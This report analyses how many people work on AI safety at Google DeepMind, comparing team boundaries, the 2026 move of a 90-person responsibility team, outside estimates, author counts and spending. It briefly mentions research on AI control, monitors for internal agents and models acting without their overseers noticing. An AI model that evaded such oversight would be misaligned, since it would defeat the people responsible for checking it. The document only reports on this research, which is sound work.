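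The Loss of Control team shows why "AGI Alignment only" is hard to count. The advertised engineer would help Google prepare to use AI systems internally that might be pursuing goals nobody intended. Most people would call that an alignment problem, yet the team has Frontier Safety in its name. Shah and Farquhar's summary puts this kind of work under its own heading, separate from Frontier Safety and oversight research. A count of AGI Alignment would leave these people out if it went by team name, but would probably include them if it went by what they study.

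The two halves chose their work differently. In early 2025 most ASAT researchers picked their own projects, provided they could find enough collaborators and persuade Shah that the work would help. Frontier Safety assigned people to particular tasks more often, because it has to test models and prepare reports even if no one would choose that work.

### Changes in the leadership

ASAT listed the same four leaders and executive sponsor in August 2024 and February 2025. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah listed only Shah as its leader.

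One of the other three, Orr, has certainly left. Orr had been Google DeepMind's director of engineering for AI safety and alignment, according to Stanford Law School's *David Orr*. Orr's undated online profile lists Safeguards lead at Anthropic as the current job and safety work at Google DeepMind as a past one. Orr must have left after February 2025, when ASAT still listed Orr among its leaders.

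Dragan's position in 2026 is unclear. *Anca Dragan*, a profile on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives Dragan's title as Director of AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, but it is also undated. The July 2026 posts don't mention Dragan, Dafoe or Legg. This is only weak evidence that any of them had moved on, because the earlier posts introduced a leadership team, while the 2026 recruiting post only named who ran ASAT.

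Shah's responsibilities may have changed less than the descriptions suggest. Colleagues were already calling him the AGI Safety lead in 2025. He also guessed that his views drove about half of the team's choices about what to work on, though he called that number completely made up. The switch from four named leaders to one could be a real reorganisation, a shorter description of the same arrangement, or some of each. It changes the headcount by three people at most.

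Whether Dragan's organisation still exists matters more. In 2024 ASAT and Gemini Safety had the same boss, so a manager could have counted both from one branch of the organisation chart. Neither July 2026 post mentions the wider organisation. If Google DeepMind has dissolved it, "ASAT plus Gemini Safety" is now a category outsiders have created, and possibly nobody inside the company keeps a total for it.

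The July descriptions also came just before Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described that change as part of a major restructuring after model delays and a string of prominent departures. DIGITIMES reported that the wider reorganisation, which moved the responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, happened in early September. ASAT's place in the company may also have changed, so the July descriptions may be out of date.

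### ASAT and Gemini Safety

ASAT and Gemini Safety are separate teams that recruit separately. In early 2025 applicants had to choose which team would review their application first, and the interviews were different. Shah warned that each team's reviewers would be less good at judging the other team's candidates. He described ASAT as driven more by research and Gemini Safety as more focused on execution and implementation. Of the two, only Gemini Safety was recruiting in Zurich. It was still hiring under its own name when Google DeepMind published the job advertisement *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* (2026).

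Someone inside the company could therefore say fairly easily which team an employee belonged to. The two teams' work is much harder to separate, which is why a member of ASAT conceded in August 2024 that there was no sharp line between them. For example, some ASAT researchers were developing activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal state while it runs, and they could already test it on current models.

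Conmy's work before Applied Interpretability began shows the same overlap. Conmy was on ASAT but worked with Gemini Safety on ways to use a model's internal state to deal with breaches of present-day safety policies. ASAT thought this was worthwhile even for someone who cared only about extreme risks, because Conmy had to solve awkward engineering problems that would otherwise have delayed later projects. Counting people by task rather than by team would have moved Conmy from AGI safety to present-day safety for the length of the project.

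In 2024 ASAT deliberately limited this sort of work. The researcher who denied that there was a sharp line thought most practical safety work had little to do with the problems ASAT studied, especially misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researcher guessed that working only on defences that people could test immediately would slow the team's research by a factor of about ten. The researcher still wanted some practical work for the feedback it gave, but not as the team's main activity while models were "still not that capable".

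Two years later, models were much more capable and the team had changed its approach. Shah and Farquhar write that ASAT used to avoid Gemini's immediate priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They now think the models that will greatly speed up AI research will probably resemble today's, so progress in aligning today's models may carry over to them. Some properties that models acquire now may also persist in their successors. If AI advances very quickly, a Gemini model released soon might itself be doing AI research, so its own alignment would matter directly.

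The resulting team, Deep Alignment, studies how the later stages of training affect Gemini's safety, then works with Gemini teams to get improvements into the released models. Someone on Deep Alignment could now be doing much the same tasks as someone on Gemini Safety.

The two still differ mainly in why the work is done. Farquhar and Shah say ASAT concentrates on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of Google DeepMind does, so Deep Alignment looks for projects that are likely to help with future systems. This is a sensible way to run a team, and a researcher can apply it to a proposed project, but it is a bad rule for an outside count. Two people could make the same change to Gemini's training for different reasons, and nobody could tell those reasons from their job titles.

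The overlap will probably grow. Farquhar and Shah expect ASAT to spend an increasing share of its effort applying its research, mainly through Deep Alignment and AI control. They admit that ASAT's focus on future systems has probably made it late to some useful opportunities with present ones.

### Frontier Safety beyond ASAT

Frontier Safety staff are harder to count, because many people outside ASAT now do this work. ASAT did much of it in August 2024, when the Frontier Safety Framework was new, but by July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described it as spread among "a huge number of teams across Google".

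It was almost inevitable that safety work would spread across several teams. Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Google, unlike its smaller rivals, put its most advanced language models into many products instead of one chatbot and one service for developers. A small team could write a policy for all those products, but carrying it out required people who ran the products, controlled access to the models or knew about a particular danger.

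The Framework has also grown, and each addition gave more people a reason to take part. The second version set out more clearly what security measures and limits on release Google would expect at each level of dangerous capability. It also added a section on misalignment, which Shah and Farquhar say was a first for any company. The third version added harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added lower capability levels that Google tracks with lighter obligations.

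The safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model Google released under the Framework, drew on research by ASAT and partner teams. ASAT studied whether a model understands its own situation and can act without its overseers noticing, and analyzed whether people can follow the model's written reasoning. Partner teams studied harmful manipulation and how to judge a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A count of ASAT would leave out the partner teams' researchers, although both groups were assessing severe risks from the same model.

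Defences involve even more teams than tests do. ASAT's interpretability researchers worked on probes, small programs that read a model's internal state and can flag attempts to misuse the model. In 2025 Applied Interpretability planned to help Frontier Safety build probes to detect people using Gemini for cyberattacks. By July 2026, ASAT had helped deploy probes in Google's products. According to Shah and Farquhar, this was complicated because it affected many parts of the company's computing infrastructure. Some of the engineers who maintain that infrastructure presumably had to help, but few people would call them safety researchers.

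A count of every contributor would include these engineers, many of whom would spend only a small part of their time on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that ASAT has 10 people who work full time on Frontier Safety, and that another 30 teams each have four people who spend a tenth of their time on it.

- A count of ASAT's Frontier Safety staff gives 10 people.
- A count of all contributors gives 130 people.
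- Their combined effort is 22 full-time equivalents, made up of 10 inside ASAT and 12 outside it.

In this example, counting only ASAT misses more than half of the effort, and counting all contributors gives a number almost six times the effort. The true proportions could be quite different. Some partner teams may work on severe risks full time, which would bring the two totals for contributors closer together.

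The spread suggests that Google as a whole was putting more effort into Frontier Safety in 2026 than in 2024, since Shah and Farquhar say the work had "expanded substantially". ASAT still carried out risk assessments with its partners but was less central to developing the defences. It's unclear whether ASAT's own part had grown, since its Frontier Safety staff could have stayed the same size or shrunk while the total across Google rose.

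### Four possible boundaries

Only one of the boundaries below has a published number.

| Boundary | Who falls inside | Public number |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Alignment only | ASAT researchers working on oversight, interpretability and related alignment problems | None |
| ASAT | AGI Alignment, ASAT's own Frontier Safety staff and its supporting engineers | 30 to 50 in August 2024, none since |
| ASAT plus Gemini Safety | ASAT and the team working on the safety of current Gemini models | None |
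| Everyone contributing to the Frontier Safety Framework | Frontier Safety staff in ASAT, and people elsewhere in Google who assess severe risks or build defences, many of them perhaps part time | None |

The second boundary contains the first, and the third contains the second. The fourth contains much of ASAT but perhaps not all of it. For example, a theorist on the oversight team might spend a year on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge, without contributing to the Framework. A total that includes all the alignment researchers and everyone working on the Framework has to add such people back in, without counting anyone twice.

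The published range fits the second row, except that it may or may not have included ASAT's support engineers.

The right row for comparing Google DeepMind with another laboratory depends on how that laboratory is organised. If it has one safety department that trains current models and also studies future risks, the fair comparison is with ASAT plus Gemini Safety, for which there is no figure. Comparing that department with only the 30 to 50 people in ASAT would understate the size of Google DeepMind's safety staff. The ASAT row is the better guide to how many people at Google DeepMind spend their time on existential risk, although Deep Alignment's closeness to Gemini Safety makes that number a little less clear than it was in 2024.

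Several other groups fall outside the first three rows, including Voices of All in Alignment and the responsibility teams that Google moved into Google DeepMind in 2024 and out again in 2026. Two senior review bodies also appear next to the teams in g-leech's sketch. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council under Legg, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. The chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility chaired the first council. People like these already hold other jobs in the company, so adding council members to a count of the safety teams would probably count some of them twice.

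## The responsibility teams that moved into DeepMind and out again

Google moved several responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in 2024. In August 2026 it told staff that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave the laboratory. Nobody has shown that these are the same people. The 90 may include some who arrived in 2024, others who already worked at the laboratory and later recruits, in unknown proportions.

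### The move in

Google reorganised in April 2024 mainly to put all its model-building work in one place, and transferred the model-building teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind. It also moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams there, Pichai told employees, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had already sent other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety. Pichai expected the changes to clarify who was accountable at each stage, and to help the people working on models and products learn from what happened to users.

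Google had another likely motive. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* noted that the company had recently paused Gemini's image generator because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures, which Pichai had called "completely unacceptable". After that, it makes sense to put the people who look for such problems next to the people who build the model, though Pichai's note did not mention the episode.

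It also didn't include any staff numbers, so outsiders can't calculate how much the transfer added to Google DeepMind's safety and responsibility staff. A number is available for the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), which checked Google's projects against the company's AI principles and probably went to Trust and Safety instead. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that RESIN had lost its founder, Jen Gennai, and that 90% of its staff had moved to Trust and Safety. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which quoted a Google spokesperson for the percentages, reported that RESIN had about 30 people. Roughly 27 therefore moved and three stayed, and apparently nobody lost their job. Pichai didn't name RESIN in April, but Trust and Safety matches the destination he gave.

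RESIN's 30 people are unrelated to the 30 at the bottom of ASAT's range, and the 90% of RESIN that moved in 2024 is not the 90-person team that moved in 2026. The 2024 move was to Trust and Safety, which was part of global affairs, Google's lobbying and public policy division. Google therefore already had responsibility staff in that division more than two years before it decided to move the 90-person team there.

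### The leadership change of 5 August 2026

Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis three weeks before the news about the 90 came out. In messages to staff on 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis said that Hassabis wanted time for "the big picture". He would become chief scientist of Alphabet and continue to lead its drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Neither message mentioned the safety or responsibility teams, although Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that it was critical to get the next steps right.

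Google did not give anyone Hassabis's old title of chief executive, which mattered more to some employees than who got the job. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous engineers who took this to mean that Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called it a small step in a continuing trend. Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to the company's California headquarters, and said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

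The transfer of the responsibility team fits the engineers' account better than the spokesperson's. Blueprint for Free Speech describes it as part of a broader integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google. The change of leader may not have caused the transfer, since Google could have planned the two together or decided to move the team while Hassabis was still in charge. The spokesperson also promised autonomy without saying which teams would remain in the laboratory.

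### The move out

Erin Woo broke the story in The Wall Street Journal in late August after reviewing the internal email that announced the move, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026). Woo had also seen discussions on an internal message board. The other accounts largely repeat Woo's, so the figure of 90 has one source. It is a good source, since the email came from inside the company, but Drecksler and DIGITIMES both write "roughly 90", and neither explains whether the figure includes contractors or vacancies.

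The team's weapons-related tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is unknown how many of the 90 run these tests and how many study the psychological effects of chatbots.

Staff told their managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini developers were building. They feared they might then not know which questions to research. DIGITIMES also reported a worry that they would be worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused. The reports don't give the number of requests or a reason for the refusals.

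Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products. According to the Russian technology site iXBT.com, in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), Helen King, the Google DeepMind vice president who leads the team, said that the team's area of work would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing power and its existing number of staff. She also said that publishing research externally would remain important. iXBT.com took its story from a news aggregator, so its account of King's assurances is several steps removed from what she said.

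Moving testers out of Google DeepMind could make them more independent or less. Google DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves new models for release, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), so testers inside the laboratory work for an organisation that wants its models to pass. Moving them out could make it easier for them to deliver bad news. But the global affairs division, where the staff moved, has to persuade governments that Google's AI is safe, so it also has reasons to dislike an alarming result. It isn't obvious which conflict of interest is worse.

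Access is the more serious problem. Google moved responsibility teams into the laboratory in 2024 mainly to put them near the models, and the 2026 transfer gives up some of that advantage. Teams outside the laboratory can still test models, as outside organisations such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute do for Google. But the company decides what outside testers can examine and when, and the 90 feared ending up in a similar position. King's promise of continued access would solve much of this if the laboratory keeps it.

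The reports about the 90 appeared in the last days of August, before the transfer was due to finish in early September, so they can't show how many arrived, whether anyone resigned or whether access has become harder.

Some resignations would be unsurprising. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, left in June 2026 over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, Nolan reported. His objection was unrelated to the responsibility team, but his departure shows that safety staff will sometimes leave over a decision made elsewhere in the company. Google could keep to King's assurance about staff numbers by replacing everyone who left, but the 90 people would then have less experience with the models.

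The only account of which teams stayed in DeepMind is weak. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned item on a news aggregator, lists teams covering model behaviour, privacy and security. "Model behaviour" could mean ASAT, Gemini Safety or both. Some research teams were evidently staying, because staff asked to transfer to them. None of the reports suggests that ASAT was leaving, and news outlets would surely have led with a decision to move Google's main AGI safety researchers to its lobbying division.

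### What the transfer does to a count

The group of 90 is larger than even the high end of ASAT's range. A count that included both groups as safety staff at Google DeepMind would have fallen sharply in September 2026, even if everybody kept the same job.

The size of the fall depends on how many other safety staff remained, which is unknown. The table shows the fall for several possible numbers, starting with the two ends of ASAT's 2024 range. It assumes that exactly 90 people moved and that none of them is also counted among those who stayed.

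| Safety staff who stayed in Google DeepMind | Total before the transfer | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 30 | 75% |
| 50 | 140 | 50 | 64% |
| 90 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 150 | 240 | 150 | 38% |

A count limited to the responsibility team and ASAT would fall by about two-thirds or three-quarters if ASAT were still the size it was in 2024. If ASAT had grown by 15% a year, to between 40 and 66 people, the fall would be 58% to 69%. A broader count that included more than 90 other people would fall by less than half. Whether Google halved the safety staff of its AI laboratory therefore depends on who counts as safety staff. Either way, the claim that it did would be misleading without the fact that the 90 people on the responsibility team still worked for Google.

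ASAT itself lost nobody in the transfer, as far as anyone has reported. The responsibility staff Google DeepMind gained in 2024 came from Google Research, so it would be a mistake to count them as an increase in Google's total.

### Work that no longer matches the reporting line

The responsibility team's work overlaps with Frontier Safety. Google says the dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Framework sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards. New models have to be tested against these thresholds, and the team's weapons-related tests are at least close to that work.

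The psychological studies are less clearly related to severe risks. The threshold for harmful manipulation concerns a model's ability to manipulate people systematically and substantially, in ways that someone could misuse to cause harm on a severe scale. A study of how a chatbot changes people's beliefs might be highly relevant to that threshold, while a study of whether lonely people become too attached to a chatbot would have little bearing on it, though it is valuable for other reasons. Without a list of the team's projects, there is no way to tell how many of the 90 should count as working on severe risks.

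Suppose, as an illustration, that 30 of them work on severe risks. If ASAT has 30 to 50 people, the total working on those risks would be 60 to 80 both before and after the transfer. A count of people inside Google DeepMind would have included all of them in August but only ASAT's 30 to 50 in September, missing between three-eighths and half of the total.

The mismatch predates the transfer. In February 2026, six months earlier, Google was already describing research on weapons risks and users' mental wellbeing as work done by its experts across the company. It also had separate testing teams, including the Content Adversarial Red Team, which attacks Google's systems to find weaknesses and completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google did not say how many people that took, and we can't infer it from the number of exercises because they could vary widely in staffing and length.

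Job titles don't settle the matter either. Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes Lue as vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs at Google DeepMind, in charge of legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. So some safety and governance staff inside the laboratory also answered to a global affairs executive. Excluding everyone under "global affairs" would drop Lue's safety staff along with the 90, even though Lue's post was in Google DeepMind. It is unclear whether Lue's teams included any of the 90, or anyone from Frontier Safety.

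### Could the 90 include some of the 30 to 50?

Very few people probably belonged to both ASAT and the responsibility teams. ASAT's researchers described the ethics and responsibility teams as separate from their own in 2024, and the two groups had different leaders, Shah and King.

Some of the 20 or so borderline people who separate the two ends of the range may be counted in both ASAT's 50 and the 90. One of them could have been a specialist in biological risks who sat in a responsibility team but spent most days on Frontier Safety tests.

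If ASAT was still the same size in 2026, with 30 definite members and 20 borderline ones, possible double counting doesn't widen the combined range of 120 to 140. The two groups would contain 140 different people if none of the borderline people belonged to the responsibility team, and 120 if all 20 did. Adding 90 to ASAT's 30 definite members already gives a low end of 120.

Overlap would matter more for the number left in the laboratory. If all 20 borderline people had left with the responsibility team, ASAT's range would have shrunk to its 30 definite members. The reports contain no evidence of this, but it could have gone unreported, because nobody has published the names of the 90 people or said which other teams they worked with.

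The figures are also two years apart. Someone ASAT counted in August 2024 could have joined the responsibility team by August 2026, or someone on that team could have moved to ASAT. The sum of 120 to 140 therefore indicates only the scale of Google DeepMind's safety staff, not the number on any particular day.

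## Outside estimates and indirect signs

Few outsiders have estimated the size of Google DeepMind's AGI safety staff. Two estimates, 20 people in 2022 and 30 in 2025, come from one researcher's counts of the whole AI safety field. The 2025 count totaled about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety.

The estimate of 20 appeared two years before the forum reply that gave 30 to 50, so it can't have been copied from that reply. Its 95% confidence interval was 5 to 60. The researcher listed another 10 people at DeepMind for non-technical work such as governance. The researcher used staff pages, conversations with employees, LinkedIn and publications, and for DeepMind collected papers tagged as safety research and counted the different authors.

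The estimate of 20 people fits well with the growth rates that ASAT published later, which imply a team of about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023. This is the best outside support for the 2024 range, but an interval as wide as 5 to 60 would have fit almost any growth history.

The September 2025 count gave Google DeepMind 30 full-time equivalents in technical safety and 10 in governance. When a reader was surprised that the technical safety figure was so low, the researcher explained that it came from estimating the staff behind the laboratory's research agendas and publications. That makes it a separate estimate from the 2024 range, although 30 is also the bottom of that range, and someone who follows the field this closely may well have seen the forum reply. The governance figure was the same as in 2022, so it may be out of date.

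The researcher admitted that 30 could be too low for Google DeepMind, because it covered only teams working full time on safety and the laboratories were growing fast. Readers who worked at other organisations in the count found large errors in both directions. The count listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of its staff said the true figure was about 18. It listed 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. If the Google DeepMind figure was too low by the same proportion as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's, the laboratory had about 54 people working on safety.

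The 2025 count can't be used to track Google DeepMind's growth, because the researcher charted the field's history by assuming that every organisation had its current number of staff from the year it began. The chart therefore shows 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, six years before it had an AGI safety team. The researcher agreed that the early figures were probably too high.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists the same seven research groups for Google DeepMind as g-leech's sketch but gives no headcount. It does estimate staff numbers for many research topics, including 30 to 60 full-time equivalents for pragmatic interpretability, the approach that Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours. Those people are spread across several companies and universities, so the estimate is little help in working out how many are at any one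 of them.

### A survey question without an answer

Google DeepMind has been directly invited to publish a number at least twice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and sends them a questionnaire. It recorded no response from Google DeepMind for the July 2025 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but the company took part in the next two, in December 2025 and July 2026.

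The Future of Life Institute twice asked companies to list their technical AI safety teams and to say which worked on the safety of current products and which on longer-term research. It also asked for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and engineers on each team, counting each person once, under their main team. Neither the responses it published in December nor those in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) include an answer to these questions from Google DeepMind.

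An answer would have been more useful than the 2024 range because the question defines who counts. Google DeepMind would presumably have listed ASAT and Gemini Safety separately, and the rule about main teams would have determined where to count people who work for both. The answer would still have left out engineers elsewhere in Google who spend a small part of their time on Frontier Safety.

Leaving the question blank is only weak evidence that the number is embarrassing. The institute told companies that they could skip difficult or inconvenient questions and that it would publish their answers. OpenAI and Anthropic named some of their teams in both editions without giving any numbers, and Meta did the same in 2026. But of the five companies that responded in July 2026, only Google DeepMind didn't name its teams, although it answered other questions in the same part of the survey. It probably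 wasn't trying to keep the names secret, since ASAT describes its research areas publicly.

Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave numbers. In December 2025 it reported 20 to 30 people across three teams, including the one responsible for the later stages of model training. In July 2026 it reported "10+" people in a single Safety Center. Because the two answers covered different groups, the lower figure may not mean that anyone left.

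### Counting authors

Author lists are public and don't depend on what anyone at the company says about the team's size. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 position paper, has 30 authors.

Some of them were not ordinary members of ASAT. Shane Legg was its executive sponsor, and Allan Dafoe ran a separate governance team. Raluca Ada Popa and Four Flynn also wrote about testing AI for cyberattacks, so they were probably security specialists. Mary Phuong is missing, although she was running tests of model capabilities in 2023 and was first author of a 2025 paper on whether models can act stealthily. Four of the eight people who wrote the interpretability team's 2025 progress report are missing too.

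A longer list of publications includes more of these people. The 14 publications from 2025 in the *Shallow Review* entry, including the position paper, have 47 different names on them. That is close to the top of the 2024 range, but a fifteenth publication would probably have added more names.

The overlap between author lists is more informative than the total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. The position paper, with 30 names, can serve as the first catch. The other 13 publications have 34 names, 17 of which are also on the position paper. The 30 would then be about half of the people publishing on the subject at Google DeepMind, for a total of roughly 60. Repeating the calculation without Legg, Dafoe and the three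 authors who wrote about cyberattacks gives 58.

This method assumes that everyone is equally likely to appear on a paper, which is untrue. Rohin Shah is on eight of the 14 publications, and prolific authors like him increase the overlap, which biases the estimate downward. Interpretability researchers publish mostly with each other, which reduces the overlap and biases the estimate upward. Some of the 14 publications are blog posts, which may not name everyone who did the research.

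The 60 would include guests and partner teams, so it is not an estimate of ASAT's size. It does suggest that dozens of people at Google DeepMind were publishing on AGI safety in 2025, which is independent evidence consistent with the 2024 reply. The 30 in the 2025 field count also looks low by comparison, unless many of the authors were visitors or worked on safety only part of the time.

Author counts are likely to become a less accurate guide to ASAT's size as it does more work on Google's products. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the oversight team's effort goes into experiments with debate that it has not yet published. Most of the team's work on defences is also unpublished. An engineer who spent 2026 on either could be missing from every author list.

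Joint papers inflate a count based on authorship because they include people from other organisations. ASAT has written with the UK AI Security Institute about monitoring AI agents, and with the research group Epoch about measuring overall AI capabilities. It was also one of many organisations that contributed to a position paper on keeping models' written reasoning readable. Anyone counting authors would have to look up each person's employer at the time.

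Author lists also keep the names of people who leave. Two of the 47, Dave Orr and Alex Turner, no longer work at Google DeepMind.

### Outside researchers

About ten ASAT members did substantial mentoring in the year to early 2025, supervising an average of five outside researchers each. These researchers, about 50 in total, produced roughly one paper for every two people. Google did not employ them, but counting them as staff would at least double the size of ASAT, based on the 2024 range.

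Many outside researchers come through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for a few months. If each of the 50 worked full time for four months (an invented figure), they would add about 17 full-time equivalents over the year. That would be a lot of extra research for a team of 30 to 50, but ASAT couldn't assign these people to test a Gemini model before its release.

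The arrangement also affects what kind of research they add. By early 2025, Shah wanted ASAT's own projects to be ones that Google would eventually use or that needed a large lab's computing power, models or confidential knowledge. When a team member wanted to do other important work, Shah was more likely to suggest mentoring or an outside collaboration. So some of the outside papers covered research that ASAT might otherwise have dropped, and they shouldn't be read as work by hidden staff on the team's main projects.

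ASAT had ten mentors, so it must have had at least ten members. Its full size is hard to estimate from these figures because the share of researchers who mentor can vary widely between teams. If ASAT had 30 to 50 members, between a fifth and a third of them were mentoring.

The more recent figure of over 70 outside pieces of work in two years is about 35 a year, compared with 25 papers in the earlier period. At the old rate of 2.5 papers per mentor, 35 a year would take 14 mentors. This does not show that ASAT grew by 40%, because advising can involve much less than supervising, a piece of work need not be a paper, and the two periods may overlap. The existing mentors could also have taken on more projects.

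### Output per person

In early 2025, ASAT guessed that Anthropic's team was larger than its own and that OpenAI's had once been about the same size as ASAT. Shah used these guesses to answer a common worry among applicants, that Google's bureaucracy would stop them from getting anything done. He said ASAT's output per person looked similar to or better than that of other AI laboratories, based on a count of AGI safety papers that he called a very dumb baseline. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published similar numbers over 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had published fewer, which put Google DeepMind ahead of both per person.

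The result is sensitive to those guesses, as the 2025 field counts show. The table divides the number of publications the *Shallow Review* lists for each company by its staff estimate from the September 2025 count.

| Company | Publications listed for 2025 | Estimated technical safety staff | Publications per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 14 | 30 | 0.47 |
| Anthropic | 21 | 40 | 0.53 |
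| OpenAI | 12 | 15 | 0.80 |

Google DeepMind comes last on these figures. But Anthropic would fall behind it with 46 people instead of 40, and it probably had more than 46 if Shah was right that its team was substantially larger. If Google DeepMind had 50 people, Anthropic would need at least 76 to fall behind. OpenAI's lead depends on an estimate of 15 people, which looks doubtful for a company that listed seven safety subteams and projects in its December 2025 survey response. The publications are also from a different year than the ones Shah compared, and the reviewers' selection is not a complete list. The table therefore doesn't refute him, and a few wrong guesses about staff can reverse the order.

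The boundary problem also applies to papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviewed research at the same three companies and included papers that dealt with large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. A paper from a Google DeepMind security team could qualify, so dividing the number of qualifying papers by the size of ASAT would credit ASAT with other people's work. Papers by the 50 outside researchers would have the same effect if Google DeepMind's total included them, and Shah did not specify whether he had included them.

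He acknowledged that papers differ in quality and that a fair comparison would include unpublished work, which outsiders can't count. A researcher who spends six months getting a monitor into Google's internal AI agents may do more for safety than one who writes two papers, but would lower the team's score.

None of this shows how large ASAT is. The argument is based on a guess about how many people each laboratory has, so any headcount derived from it would just be that guess.

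### Google's spending

Shah also pointed to spending as evidence that Google took AGI safety seriously. He was unsure whether Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on its technical AGI safety team. Machine learning researchers and the computing power they use are expensive.

The comparison was rough, since Shah had only skimmed a list of the charity's grants. He left out its two largest AI grants, $55 million for a policy research centre and $30 million to OpenAI, because he did not consider them technical safety funding. For Google, he counted only the operating costs of the team motivated by AGI safety, not other teams doing relevant work, such as research on robustness, or Google's support for outside testers.

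Those choices seem reasonable, though someone who thought the OpenAI grant had bought safety research would add $30 million to the charity's spending. The bigger weakness is that Shah gave no total for either organisation. He also said he was unsure which had spent more, which is weaker than saying that Google had matched the charity.

Even an exact spending total would not be enough to work out the size of the team. Suppose Google had spent $90 million by the end of 2024. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, that would pay for 90 person-years of work; at $500,000 a year, it would pay for 180. A team of ten people every year from 2016 to 2024 would do 90 person-years of work, but so could one that grew from 2 people to 28. Converting Google's spending into a current headcount would require the cost per person and the team's size in each earlier year, and Google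 has published neither.

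## Google DeepMind's total headcount and the safety teams' share of it

AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety made up roughly 1% of Google DeepMind in August 2024, when a researcher put their size at 30 to 50 people. Outsiders can't be much more precise, because the laboratory's total headcount is also uncertain. Published figures for early 2026 range from about 4,000 to about 8,000 people.

### How many people work at Google DeepMind

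The most useful total comes from The Information, a technology news site that sells organisation charts of large companies. Its chart of Google DeepMind gives around 5,600 employees, up from 2,500 two years earlier. The site last updated the chart on 8 September 2025, but both numbers were already in the 18 March 2025 version. So the 5,600 figure dates from March 2025 at the latest, and the 2,500 figure from early 2023, around when DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

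It is unclear whether the 2,500 includes Brain. If it covers only the old DeepMind, the merger accounts for part of the increase of 3,100. Several other Google teams, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot, also moved into the laboratory over the two years, so another part of the increase is people who already worked at Google.

Another common figure, about 6,000 for 2025, comes from a Wall Street Journal report that August about Microsoft recruiting Google's AI staff. Oninvest's summary of the report, *Microsoft has begun poaching Google's AI talent, using Meta tactics*, uses the number to illustrate a complaint about bureaucracy at a laboratory that used to be small. The figure is rounded and incidental to the story, but it is consistent with a laboratory that had 5,600 people in March and was still growing.

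The two highest figures, both for 2026, have no clear source. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026), a blog post from March, calls the laboratory a 7,600-person division. MokaHR, which sells recruitment software, puts the headcount at around 8,000 by early 2026, up from 1,567 in 2022. The 2022 number must describe DeepMind alone, since the merger had not happened, so the fivefold rise compares two different organisations.

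Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, estimated that Google DeepMind had 4,013 employees in March 2026, 1,600 fewer than The Information gave a year earlier. The gap reflects a difference between the two sources, not a loss of 1,600 people. Revelio's figure for the first quarter of 2025 was 3,008, little more than half of The Information's, and its quarterly series rises throughout.

Revelio probably relies heavily on online profiles, so its count may well miss people whose teams moved into Google DeepMind from another part of Google and who still list Google as their employer. The gap between the two sources supports this explanation, as it grew from about 700 people in early 2023 to 2,600 two years later, after Google had moved several teams into the laboratory.

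Some of Revelio's details are also doubtful. It reports growth of 2.5% for the year to March 2026, but also a rise of 1,005 people from 3,008, which is 33%. It puts 883 people in sales and marketing, more than a fifth of the total, which seems high for a research laboratory, even one that runs a chatbot.

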